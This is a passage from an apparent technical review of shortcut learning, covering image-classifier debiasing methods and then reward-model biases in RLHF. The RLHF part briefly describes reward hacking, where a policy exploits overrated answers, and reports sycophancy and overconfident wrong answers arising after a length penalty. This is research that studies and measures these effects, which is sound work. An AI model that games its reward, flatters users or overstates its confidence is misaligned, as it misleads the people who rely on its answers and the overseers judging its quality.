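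A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most (16 by default) and keeps the head that gets more of them right. On a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched birds in the labelled data, DivDis scored 82.4% on its worst group, while three other ways of training a pair of predictors scored 33% to 36%. DivDis did worse on the standard CelebA data, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. JTT reached 81.1% there when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but only 40.6% without them.

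D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains one model in the ordinary way and then a second that must fit the same labels but contradict the first on unlabelled data. For each unlabelled picture it adds the penalty

−ln(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the first model's probabilities for the two labels, and q₁ and q₂ are the second's. If the first model is certain of a label, the penalty is 2.30 when the second gives that label 90% and 0.11 when it gives it 10%.

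When digit colour always matched the label in training, accuracy on randomly coloured digits rose from 12.3% to 90.2%. On Dominoes images with cars and trucks, where the digit was the shortcut, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3%. The Dominoes gain shrank to 8 points when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the second model may learn to tell the unlabelled data from the training data. It can then use the same shortcut as the first model and reverse its answers on anything that looks unfamiliar.

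DivDis and D-BAT need different unlabelled data. If half the cows and camels in the unlabelled photographs are on their usual background, a classifier based on the animal agrees with one based on the background half the time, so their answers are independent, as DivDis requires. D-BAT requires them to differ on every photograph, which happens only if every animal is on the unusual background. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed this on the digit and vehicle pictures. Each method was most accurate at its own ideal mixture and lost up to 30 points away from it. A designer would usually need labels to know what mixture a set of photographs contains.

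On standard benchmarks, using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered performance by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that made one architecture succeed while another did no better than chance, or data that reversed the result. Training more than two predictors brought no meaningful improvement. This is a problem for data with several shortcuts, because the second predictor only has to differ from the first, which it could do by using another shortcut.

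### Choosing among the candidates

Even after a network has learned both the animal and the background, all the methods described here rely on an assumption or extra information to determine which one it uses. Invariance penalties applied to FeAT's features require environments in which the shortcut's reliability varies. Generative classifiers and equal margins favour the feature that predicts the label most consistently. If grass accompanies every cow in training, the background is as consistent as the animal, so this criterion doesn't distinguish them.

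Choosing between two good candidate heads can take only a few labels. If the heads disagree on a set of pictures and one is right on 80% of them, sixteen labels from that set will identify the better head more than 99% of the time. But if neither head has learned the intended feature, no number of labels will help, which is why Benoit and colleagues regard finding the candidates as the critical stage.

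The HappyFaces benchmark, from the company Aligned AI, tests whether an algorithm can learn both of two features that fit the labels, whereas most benchmarks score only the feature their designers intended. Its pictures show smiling or unsmiling faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled pictures the word always matches the expression, so the labels could refer to either. The algorithm also gets unlabelled pictures, including some where the two don't match, and must produce one classifier for expressions and one for words. If both classifiers rely on the word, one scores 100% and the other 50%, so only an average above 75% shows that the algorithm has separated the two features.

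The benchmark varies the share of mismatched pictures because a system in use might encounter very few before it has to act. DivDis works best when about half are mismatched. When the benchmark was released, the best result with only 10% mismatched was 92.5%, from the company's own method. Asking about one mismatched picture would then be enough to choose between the classifiers.

Lee and colleagues describe another way to choose a head, without labels from the new distribution. They used a visualisation technique to highlight the parts of a training picture that influenced each head. On the digit and vehicle pictures, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so a person who knew that the vehicle mattered could pick the right head from a single picture. The designer could instead use this knowledge to guide the network during training, by marking the relevant part of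 each picture beforehand.

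## How can a designer show the model which features are intended?

A designer can indicate the intended feature by marking the relevant part of a picture, editing training examples, supplying a small dataset without the shortcut, or listing concepts that the answer should depend on. These all add information that the labels don't contain. Some methods use this information to encourage reliance on the intended feature, while others use it only to discourage reliance on everything else.

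### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used marks that show which inputs should not matter. The mark A_nd is 1 if input number *d* is irrelevant in example *n*, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

−Σ log(probability of the correct label) + λ₁ Σ (A_nd · g_nd)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the last is a standard penalty on the weights θ. In the middle term, g_nd is the input gradient, which measures how fast the sum of the network's log probabilities for all the labels changes as one input number changes. An unmarked example adds nothing to this term, so a designer doesn't have to mark all the data.

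One test used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on digits without patches. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy rose to the level achieved on digits without patches.

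This is suppression, although it draws on a person's knowledge of the task. Suppose a network's score is w_b·*b* + w_s·*s*, where *b* is the evidence from the bird and *s* the evidence from the background. If the background is marked, the middle term penalises w_s and does nothing to encourage a larger w_b. A classifier that always answers "landbird" incurs no penalty. A promotion term would instead add a loss whenever the network was too insensitive to the bird, for example

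μ · max(0, τ − |w_b|)²

where τ is the lowest acceptable sensitivity and μ sets the strength. The constant classifier would then incur a loss of μτ².

Ross and colleagues considered making the gradients large on relevant inputs but decided against it, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and they should often be small when an example is far from the decision boundary. If the network gives a label probability *p*, the gradient of *p* with respect to an input *b* with weight w_b is p(1 − p)·w_b. This is 0.25·w_b when the network is undecided but only about 0.01·w_b when it is 99% confident, so requiring a large gradient everywhere would penalise confident correct answers. A large gradient also shows only that the marked pixels affect the answer, so the network might still be unable to tell a gull from a sparrow.

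Designers come closer to promoting the intended feature when they penalise reliance on everything else. In another experiment, the researchers used tiny pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules: whether the four corner pixels matched, or whether three pixels at the top were all different colours. Networks consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising reliance on the corners made them learn the other rule, but lowered accuracy when there was little training data. Penalising reliance on every pixel except the three at the top raised accuracy for a given amount of data. Both penalties ruled out the corner shortcut, but only the second narrowed down where the other useful pixels were.

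### Penalising gradients over a wider range

An input gradient describes the network only at one exact input. Suppose the network's score on Decoy MNIST changes with the patch's shade in steps, flat at every shade in the training data and steep in between. The gradient with respect to the patch is then zero on every training image, so the penalty is zero even though the network still uses the patch.

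Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient within a region around each example:

ordinary loss + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε

Here m marks the irrelevant inputs, ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, and ξ is a change that affects only the marked inputs. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so the researchers tried three approximations: sampling random changes, searching step by step for a bad one, and calculating an upper bound on the maximum. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

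| Dataset | Ordinary training | Original penalty | Random sampling | Search | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Skin pictures with added patches | 48.4% | 68.3% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews with an added word | 0.1% | 64.7% | 74.0% | 83.0% | – |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

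At least one version beat the original penalty on every dataset, though some results varied a lot between runs. For example, random sampling on the plant pictures had a standard deviation of 29 points.

The ISIC results show that a penalty on irrelevant inputs can also affect how a network uses the intended feature. About half of the benign lesions in ISIC appear with a coloured patch, which a network can use as a sign that the lesion is harmless. The original penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered the average across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues calculated that the penalty had made the possible variation in the input gradient more than 200 times smaller, both in the marked regions and elsewhere. They concluded that the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch. Their own penalty also has no term that rewards using the lesion,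 but random sampling raised the average to 87.3%.

It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the marks. When the researchers varied the weight penalty and the share of marked examples separately on Decoy MNIST, only the weight penalty clearly affected the older methods and the search version. Some of the robustness that earlier studies attributed to marks may therefore have come from smaller weights. The upper-bound version, by contrast, worked without a weight penalty, and its accuracy collapsed only when no examples were marked. However, its accuracy fell quickly when the researchers changed the network's size, and they report no results for it on their two largest models.

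### Edits that change the label and edits that keep it

A counterfactual edit can replace a gull with a sparrow, keep the lake and change the label to "landbird". It can also replace the lake with a forest and keep both the gull and the label. Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that edits which change the label make a model more sensitive to changes that should matter, while edits which keep the label make it less sensitive to changes that shouldn't. The first kind of edit is promotion, and the second is suppression, as in Alavi's PEEL procedure.

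Changing the label also suppresses the shortcut. Suppose an example has two intended features, r₁ and r₂, and a shortcut *s*. Its label *y* is +1 or −1, and the editor changes only r₁:

original: (r₁, r₂, s) with label y

edited: (r₁′, r₂, s) with label −y

Across the pair, the products of the shortcut and the label sum to s·y − s·y = 0, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The same is true of r₂, although it is an intended feature. Training on such pairs therefore teaches a model to ignore any intended feature that the editors did not change.

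Joshi and He illustrate this with an example from natural language inference. The premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking". If every edit changes the verb, a model can learn to look only at verbs and miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

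They also proved that, in a linear model, incomplete edits can be worse than none. When the shortcut is as strong as the intended features combined, they report that edits do harm if they cover less than about 77% of the intended features' strength. Their stated assumptions seem to give 50% instead, but under either figure a designer who edits one minor feature would do better to leave the data unedited.

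Their experiments on RoBERTa showed the same effect. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and each edited set paired 700 originals with 700 edits of one type. The columns show accuracy on test examples that editors had changed in different ways.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
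| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type but lowered it on the others. A broader type, which replaced whole phrases, generalized better. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size raised accuracy on MNLI, the out-of-distribution test.

The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. People often turned a sentence into a contradiction by adding "not", so negation predicted contradiction more reliably in the edited data than in the original. On MNLI examples with a negation but no contradiction, models trained on the edited data had 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

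These problems help explain why label-changing edits have had mixed results. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that adding edited examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. Joshi and He found that edited examples had an advantage on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With the full set of edits, BERT scored half a point higher than with ordinary data, while RoBERTa, which is better pretrained, scored nearly four points lower.

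More varied edits seem to work better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely than human editors who make the smallest possible change. Sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than those trained on the human edits on most out-of-distribution test sets. The evidence is therefore stronger against narrow edits than against changing the intended feature.

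### Masking whatever the network relies on

Another method builds its edits without any human marks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, start from the observation that a network might recognise a swan only by its head, although the neck or wings would also be enough. Their method, SS-CA, finds the regions that the network's decision depends on, weakens them, and trains the network to give the same label anyway:

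1. Choose a rival class that the network considers likely, such as "coot" for a picture of a goose.
2. Divide the picture into regions and select, one at a time, those whose removal most favours the rival.
3. Keep the selection only if weakening it reduces the network's lead for the correct class without changing its answer.
4. Fill the selected regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average-coloured content, and add the picture to the training data with its original label.

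On the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, this raised the accuracy of a CLIP model from 71.4% to 77.1%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions, accuracy rose from 31.6% to 49.7%. The researchers froze CLIP's image encoder and trained only a linear layer on top, so the gain came entirely from better use of existing features. Much of the gain depended on how they filled the regions, as the method reached only 34.8% on ImageNet-R before they added the mixed filling. A ResNet-101 trained as a whole improved much less. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points on ImageNet-R and fell by 0.1 points on ordinary ImageNet.

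SS-CA makes a network use more features, but it can't tell intended features from shortcuts, so the extra ones may be either. If the network relies on the lake, weakening the lake pushes training towards the swan. If it relies on the swan's head, weakening the head may push training towards the wings or the lake. The tests measured accuracy on new kinds of picture, not reliance on any particular shortcut, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

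### Learning from a teacher trained on cleaner data

A small dataset without the shortcut can show a network what to use without anyone marking or describing it. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, first trained a "teacher" network on a clean 20% of the data. They then trained a "student" network on the other 80%, which contained a shortcut. The student's loss was

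ordinary loss + Σᵢ αᵢ · KL(student's answer at layer i ‖ teacher's answer at layer i)

A small linear classifier attached to each layer produces probabilities for the possible answers. The student model has to fit its own labels while keeping these probabilities close to the teacher model's at each layer, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

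The researchers added artificial shortcuts to chest X-rays, such as faint noise across the whole picture or a small square in a random place. In the student's training data, the shortcut always matched the diagnosis. The three test sets were a balanced set, in which the shortcut was equally common in sick and healthy patients; a clean set, which had no shortcut; and a set from another hospital.

The scores below are for detecting a collapsed lung. Each is the chance that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

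| Shortcut in training | Training | Balanced | Clean | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ordinary | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.461 |
| Noise | With teacher | 0.689 | 0.741 | 0.733 |
| Square in a random place | Ordinary | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.688 |
| Square in a random place | With teacher | 0.761 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| None | Ordinary | 0.709 with noise, 0.752 with square | 0.754 | 0.737 |

On the balanced set, ordinary training seems to have failed about equally badly with either shortcut, but the two networks differed on the clean set. The network trained with squares could still detect the condition on X-rays without squares, so it had learned useful features that the shortcut had outweighed. The network trained with noise did no better than guessing even on clean X-rays, because its answers made no use of clinical features. It may still have encoded some of them, but only refitting its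 last layer could show this.

Testing the students on X-rays from the new hospital checks what they learned in place of the shortcut. A student could ignore the noise and do well on clean X-rays by using some other cue specific to the original hospital. At the new hospital, the students trained with a teacher did about as well as the network trained entirely on clean data, or slightly better, which suggests that they mostly used features of the disease.

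The researchers also tested suppression alone by replacing the teacher with a penalty on confident answers at every layer, which discourages easy shortcuts but gives no information about the disease. They measured reliance on the shortcut as the difference in detection rate between sick patients for whom the shortcut was helpful and those for whom it was misleading. For a square in a fixed place, this difference was 1.00 under ordinary training, 0.11 with the confidence penalty and 0.08 with the teacher. Although the penalty reduced reliance on the square nearly as much as the teacher did, it left the network worse at finding the disease, with a score of 0.677 on the balanced set compared with 0.747 with the teacher. Using a teacher trained only on ImageNet gave a score of 0.660, so general visual knowledge could not replace examples of the task.

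The confidence penalty can suppress clinical features as well as shortcuts, and the teacher was trained on clean images that the penalised network was not given. Comparing distillation with last-layer retraining on the same clean images would help to separate the benefit of the data from that of distillation. The guidance at earlier layers evidently mattered, though, because copying only the teacher's final answers worked much worse, with a score of 0.640 and a difference in detection rates of 0.66.

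The teacher's data must be fairly clean. The student did about as well as a network trained on clean data when 15% of the sick patients in the teacher's data had the randomly placed square, but noise or a fixed square did noticeable harm when only 5% had it. Obvious shortcuts are therefore the most important to remove, and they are also the easiest for a person to find.

### Combining known concepts with learned ones

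Experts can often name some of the things a diagnosis should depend on, such as bone spurs for arthritis. A concept bottleneck model first predicts these concepts from the picture, then predicts the label from the concepts alone. It can't use a scanner's markings unless they affect the predicted concepts, but it also can't use any sign that the experts left out. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a narrowed windpipe called a saber sheath trachea. It helped a network recognise a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but most clinicians would not think to list it.

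Their models keep the known concepts and allow the network to learn others. Let C be a known concept, U an unknown one and S a shortcut. The true answer is

Y = C + U

and in training S always equals C. Any prediction of the form (1 − t)·C + U + t·S then fits the training data perfectly, and the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights has t = 0.5, so it relies on the shortcut. A concept bottleneck model avoids S but loses U.

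One of their methods predicts Y from C first, then trains a second model on the remaining error. If U is unrelated to C and S, the remaining error is U, and the shortcut doesn't help the second model predict it. The method fails if U is related to them. Suppose all three have a variance of 1 and U has a correlation of 0.6 with C, and therefore with S. The first model gives C a weight of 1.6, because C also predicts part of U. The remaining error is U − 0.6·C, and the second model can correct for the excess weight by using either C or S. The smallest weights split the correction equally, which gives a final prediction of 1.3·C + U − 0.3·S.

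Their other method trains both parts together and penalises weights on learned features more heavily than weights on known concepts. If θ_c are the weights on known concepts and θ_x those on learned features, the penalty is

‖θ_x‖₁ + √(‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖·‖₂² is the sum of their squares. In the example, the penalty is 2.41 when C gets all the weight that could be divided between C and S, and 3.08 when they split it equally. The model therefore drops the shortcut but keeps U, because dropping U would make its predictions worse. Wang and colleagues recommend using the strongest penalty that doesn't significantly lower accuracy on familiar data, and report that both methods reduced shortcut learning on two real datasets.

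This method combines promotion and suppression. The known concepts supply intended features, and the penalty discourages the model from using anything that only duplicates them. The guarantee holds only if the shortcut adds no information beyond the known concepts. If the shortcut imitates an unknown concept instead, the method can't separate the two, much as Hong and colleagues found for L1 penalties.

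The known concepts must also mean what their names suggest. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out that a concept-based model can be accurate while its concepts are poor, even when a designer fixes in advance how the concepts determine the answer. Leakage is a related problem, as Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*. When a network gives a bone spur a probability of 0.83 instead of a plain yes, that number can carry extra information about the picture. Even after a designer deletes an unwanted concept from a trained model, the shortcut can survive if the network's concepts are incomplete or entangled with one another, according to *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks Through Intervention*.

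### Cost, gaps and mistakes

Some forms of this information take more work to provide than others. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an example takes a crowdworker about as long as writing a new one. The edits brought no extra benefit in their experiments, so they see no obvious value in paying for them as training data under current procedures. Marks and clean examples can take less work, because a few may be enough. Ross and colleagues used 50 marked pictures to change which rule a network learned, though some had to appear in every training batch. On skin pictures, Boland and colleagues still saw a substantial reduction in shortcut reliance when the teacher had only 56 images.

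Marks show only where a feature is, so they help little against noise that covers the whole picture, or when the intended feature and the shortcut are in the same place. A mark around a cat, for example, doesn't indicate whether the network should use the cat's shape or the texture of its fur. Clean examples can work in such cases, but someone must know enough about the shortcut to leave it out.

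Inaccurate marks can do more harm than missing ones. Ghitu and colleagues shrank, enlarged and moved the marked regions on their two image datasets with added patches. Shrinking them made little difference. Enlarging them did the most harm, because the marks then covered part of the intended feature and training suppressed it. A designer who is unsure where an object ends should therefore leave the doubtful pixels unmarked. Partly for this reason, Ross and colleagues used a penalty instead of deleting the marked inputs. With a penalty, a network can still use a wrongly marked feature if it reduces the ordinary loss enough.

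The problem is harder if the designer misidentifies the intended feature altogether. In Wang and colleagues' example, C and S are identical in the training data. If the designer listed S as the known concept, the model trained with the penalty would put all the weight on S and none on C, and would fit the data just as well. Validation data from the same source would not reveal the error. The designer would need examples in which C and S differ, such as X-rays from a hospital with a different scanner.

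## Do reward models need more than penalties on length and flattery?

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the answer. Engineers usually build one by attaching a linear layer to a language model and training it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person chose one and rejected the other. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the standard loss on such a pair:

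−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same reward and 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher. It depends on which answer the person chose, but not on why. If people tend to choose longer answers, perhaps because these often contain more information, the model can lower its loss by rewarding length itself. If they prefer answers that agree with them, it can reward agreement, which researchers call sycophancy.

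These shortcuts matter more in a reward model than in a classifier, because developers use the reward to train another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, writes answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A bird classifier fails when it happens to be shown a gull in a forest, whereas training pushes the policy towards whatever answers the reward model overrates, which is known as reward hacking. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for length or flattery from the reward.

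### What a penalty can do to the policy

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that correcting a reward for one bias may only redirect the policy onto other features that correlate with that bias, much as image classifiers switch between shortcuts. They call this reward bias substitution. To identify it, they compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward, meaning the quality people want, went up or down, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

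| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The same correction can also fall into different categories depending on which answers the designer used to fit it, such as answers judged by people or by another language model.

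The right-hand column counts any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease, so it is broader than its labels suggest. If a length penalty also made a policy less sycophantic, the result would still count as contaminated.

Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against a public reward model, with a penalty for length:

corrected reward = reward − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

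At λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points for every 100 tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. The researchers trained four policies at each of three penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
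| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and didn't change multiple-choice accuracy, but on open questions the policy was wrong more often and stated higher confidence. A team that checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this. Before any of this training, the model scored 56% on TriviaQA with a stated confidence of 81%. The policies trained without a penalty had almost the same figures, so RLHF alone didn't cause the drop in accuracy or the rise in confidence.

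Lamparth and colleagues class the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. They attribute it to reward models favouring confident answers over hedged ones, and to the length penalty removing the hedging. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the policy's reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy. An overly strong penalty, accompanied by a small rise in confidence, would also fit that pattern. The four runs must also have differed considerably, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 spans 29% to 52%. The experiment does establish that a penalty can reduce what it targets and still make the policy worse at something nobody was checking.

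Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy changed its answer when a user asked if it was sure, showed no clear change. Lamparth and colleagues did find a link between sycophancy and length in a different setting. They examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a penalty on length could favour flattery in such cases.

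### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model on a fixed collection of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. They prove that no score computed on such a collection can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in it.

The proof uses a very simple policy. Three numbers describe each answer: its length, a second spurious feature such as confidence, and its true quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. Training also includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference policy, which is the language model before RLHF. If the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward gives the three numbers the weights c, the trained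 policy's average answer is

Σc / β

The correction changes the weights from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). The average of each feature therefore changes by

−(covariance of that feature with length) / β

where the covariance is the one among the reference policy's own answers. Four reference policies give the four outcomes below, with β = 1. The value 0.1 stands for a covariance that the proof leaves as δ.

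| Covariance of length with second feature | Covariance of length with quality | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same reward model, correction and audit answers, so any score computed from them is also the same. The outcome depends on how length correlates with other features in the answers this particular policy would write, and the audit answers contain no information about that.

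In the row for harmful substitution, the second spurious feature falls, so the row is an odd example of one bias replacing another. Reversing the sign of that feature's covariance with length makes it rise by 0.5 instead, and the argument still holds.

The result depends on the audit answers coming from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If they come from the reference policy, an evaluator can estimate what training would produce by weighting each answer in proportion to e^(reward/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely generates.

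Tests that only check how a reward model ranks answers also miss changes in the scale of its rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the ranking doesn't change, but the policy behaves as if β had doubled, so it moves less far from its starting point.

A second theorem states that measuring the true reward and the other spurious features on the policies' own answers, before and after the correction, is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those quantities define the table. In practice, nobody can measure true reward directly or has a complete list of spurious features, so a designer can establish only that no substitution took place among the features measured. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more reference policies.

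Fixed tests are still informative. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models and found a rank correlation of 0.75 between accuracy on RewardBench, a standard fixed test, and the quality of the answers the models selected. The correlation was 0.61 for policies trained by reinforcement learning. A higher score is therefore some reason to expect a better policy, but it doesn't guarantee one.

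### Two published corrections and thirty papers

The researchers re-tested two length corrections on five reward models to see whether the gap matters for methods in use. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers from a small language model and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N selection.

One correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve that predicts reward from length and subtracts it. Across all answers to general prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Four of the five reward models now preferred shorter answers, where only one had before. On school mathematics problems, all five ended up preferring longer ones. A single curve used for all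 prompts can remove the overall trend and still overcorrect within each prompt. After the correction, two reward models selected worse answers to general prompts and two selected better ones. On the mathematics problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The other correction, by Fein and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on *Reward Bias Substitution*, removes the direction in the reward model's last layer that separates long answers from short ones to the same prompt. It brought the correlation within general prompts closer to zero for all five reward models. For four of them, the answers selected after the correction won between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons with those selected by the uncorrected versions. For the fifth, they won only 46.2%. That model had slightly preferred shorter answers before the correction, so it had little length bias to remove.

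A well-targeted correction for length often helps. These tests did not measure other spurious features, so the failures could come from overcorrection rather than from reliance on a different spurious feature.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases:

- Five had at least one setting in which the true reward appeared to fall. For two of these, the evidence is the re-test above.
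- Twelve reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen did not isolate the effect on a policy's quality at all.

None of the 30 supplied the measurements needed to certify success, so this finding can't be used to estimate how often substitution happens. The standard is also strict, since it requires every other spurious feature on the designer's list to stay the same.

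### Reducing sensitivity to style during training

Designers can also suppress shortcuts while the reward model is learning, instead of correcting its output afterwards. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, rewrite each chosen answer with simple rules that change its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases but are meant to keep its content. They then check how much the current reward model's preference depends on those changes. If m is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one and m′ is its lead after a rewrite, the sensitivity of the pair is

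s = average of |m − m′| + μ · (share of rewrites that reverse the preference)

where μ sets the cost of a reversal. The pair then gets the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

in the ordinary loss. A lead that drops from 1.5 to 0.9 when the bullet points disappear gives a sensitivity of 0.6, so the pair counts for 0.4 of a normal one. The rewritten answers serve only to set the weights. This resembles the example reweighting that Ravichander and colleagues tested, with the model's own reactions in place of a separate shortcut model.

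The clearest gains were on the hard part of the RM-Bench test set, where the worse answer in each pair has the more attractive style. Accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy hardly changed on the easy part, where the better answer has the more attractive style.

Guessing would give 50% on these pairs. The smaller model scored below that before suppression because style misled it, and exactly 50% afterwards. Suppression seems to have removed a harmful influence without teaching the model much about which answers are better when style is misleading.

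How often the sensitivities are updated made a large difference. With the smaller model on the hard pairs, the results were:

| When the sensitivities are calculated | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% |
| At the lowest of three repeat rates | 44.1% |
| At the highest of three repeat rates | 48.4% |
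| Throughout training | 50.0% |

Using scores computed before training worked worse than using no scores. Liu and colleagues explain that an untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts, so the scores identify the wrong pairs, and down-weighting those pairs discards useful preferences.

The method can only address the kinds of style its rules change. The researchers rewrote only the chosen answers, although rejected ones may contain shortcuts too. They also did not train a policy on the result.

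CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues, doesn't require a list of shortcuts. It splits the reward model's representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second predictor, the adversary, is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the encoder is trained to make this impossible. They report reward models that are more robust and less sensitive to length and sycophancy. But the training objective doesn't guarantee this, because preference labels don't distinguish the features people cared about from others that also predict their choices. If people chose longer answers in the training data, length helps predict their preferences, so the adversarial training pushes it out of the part meant for shortcuts and into the part that determines the reward. A separate penalty on the amount of information in the reward part may explain why the method works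 anyway.

### Rewarding answers that reflect the prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, argue that weakening particular cues does not encourage a reward model to base its preferences on what the prompt asked for. They add a signal meant to encourage this, based on the idea that if an answer addresses its prompt, you should be able to work out the prompt from the answer.

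They built the signal, which they call the semantic alignment score, in three steps:

1. They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different large language models.
2. They turned each answer into a sparse list of features, u, using a network trained earlier to break down the internal activations of Llama-3-8B. They took the prompt's embedding, x, from a middle layer of the same model.
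3. They fitted a linear decoder, with weights L and offset b, to predict the prompt's embedding from the features of any of its answers.

The score of an answer is the squared error of that prediction:

s = ‖Lu + b − x‖²

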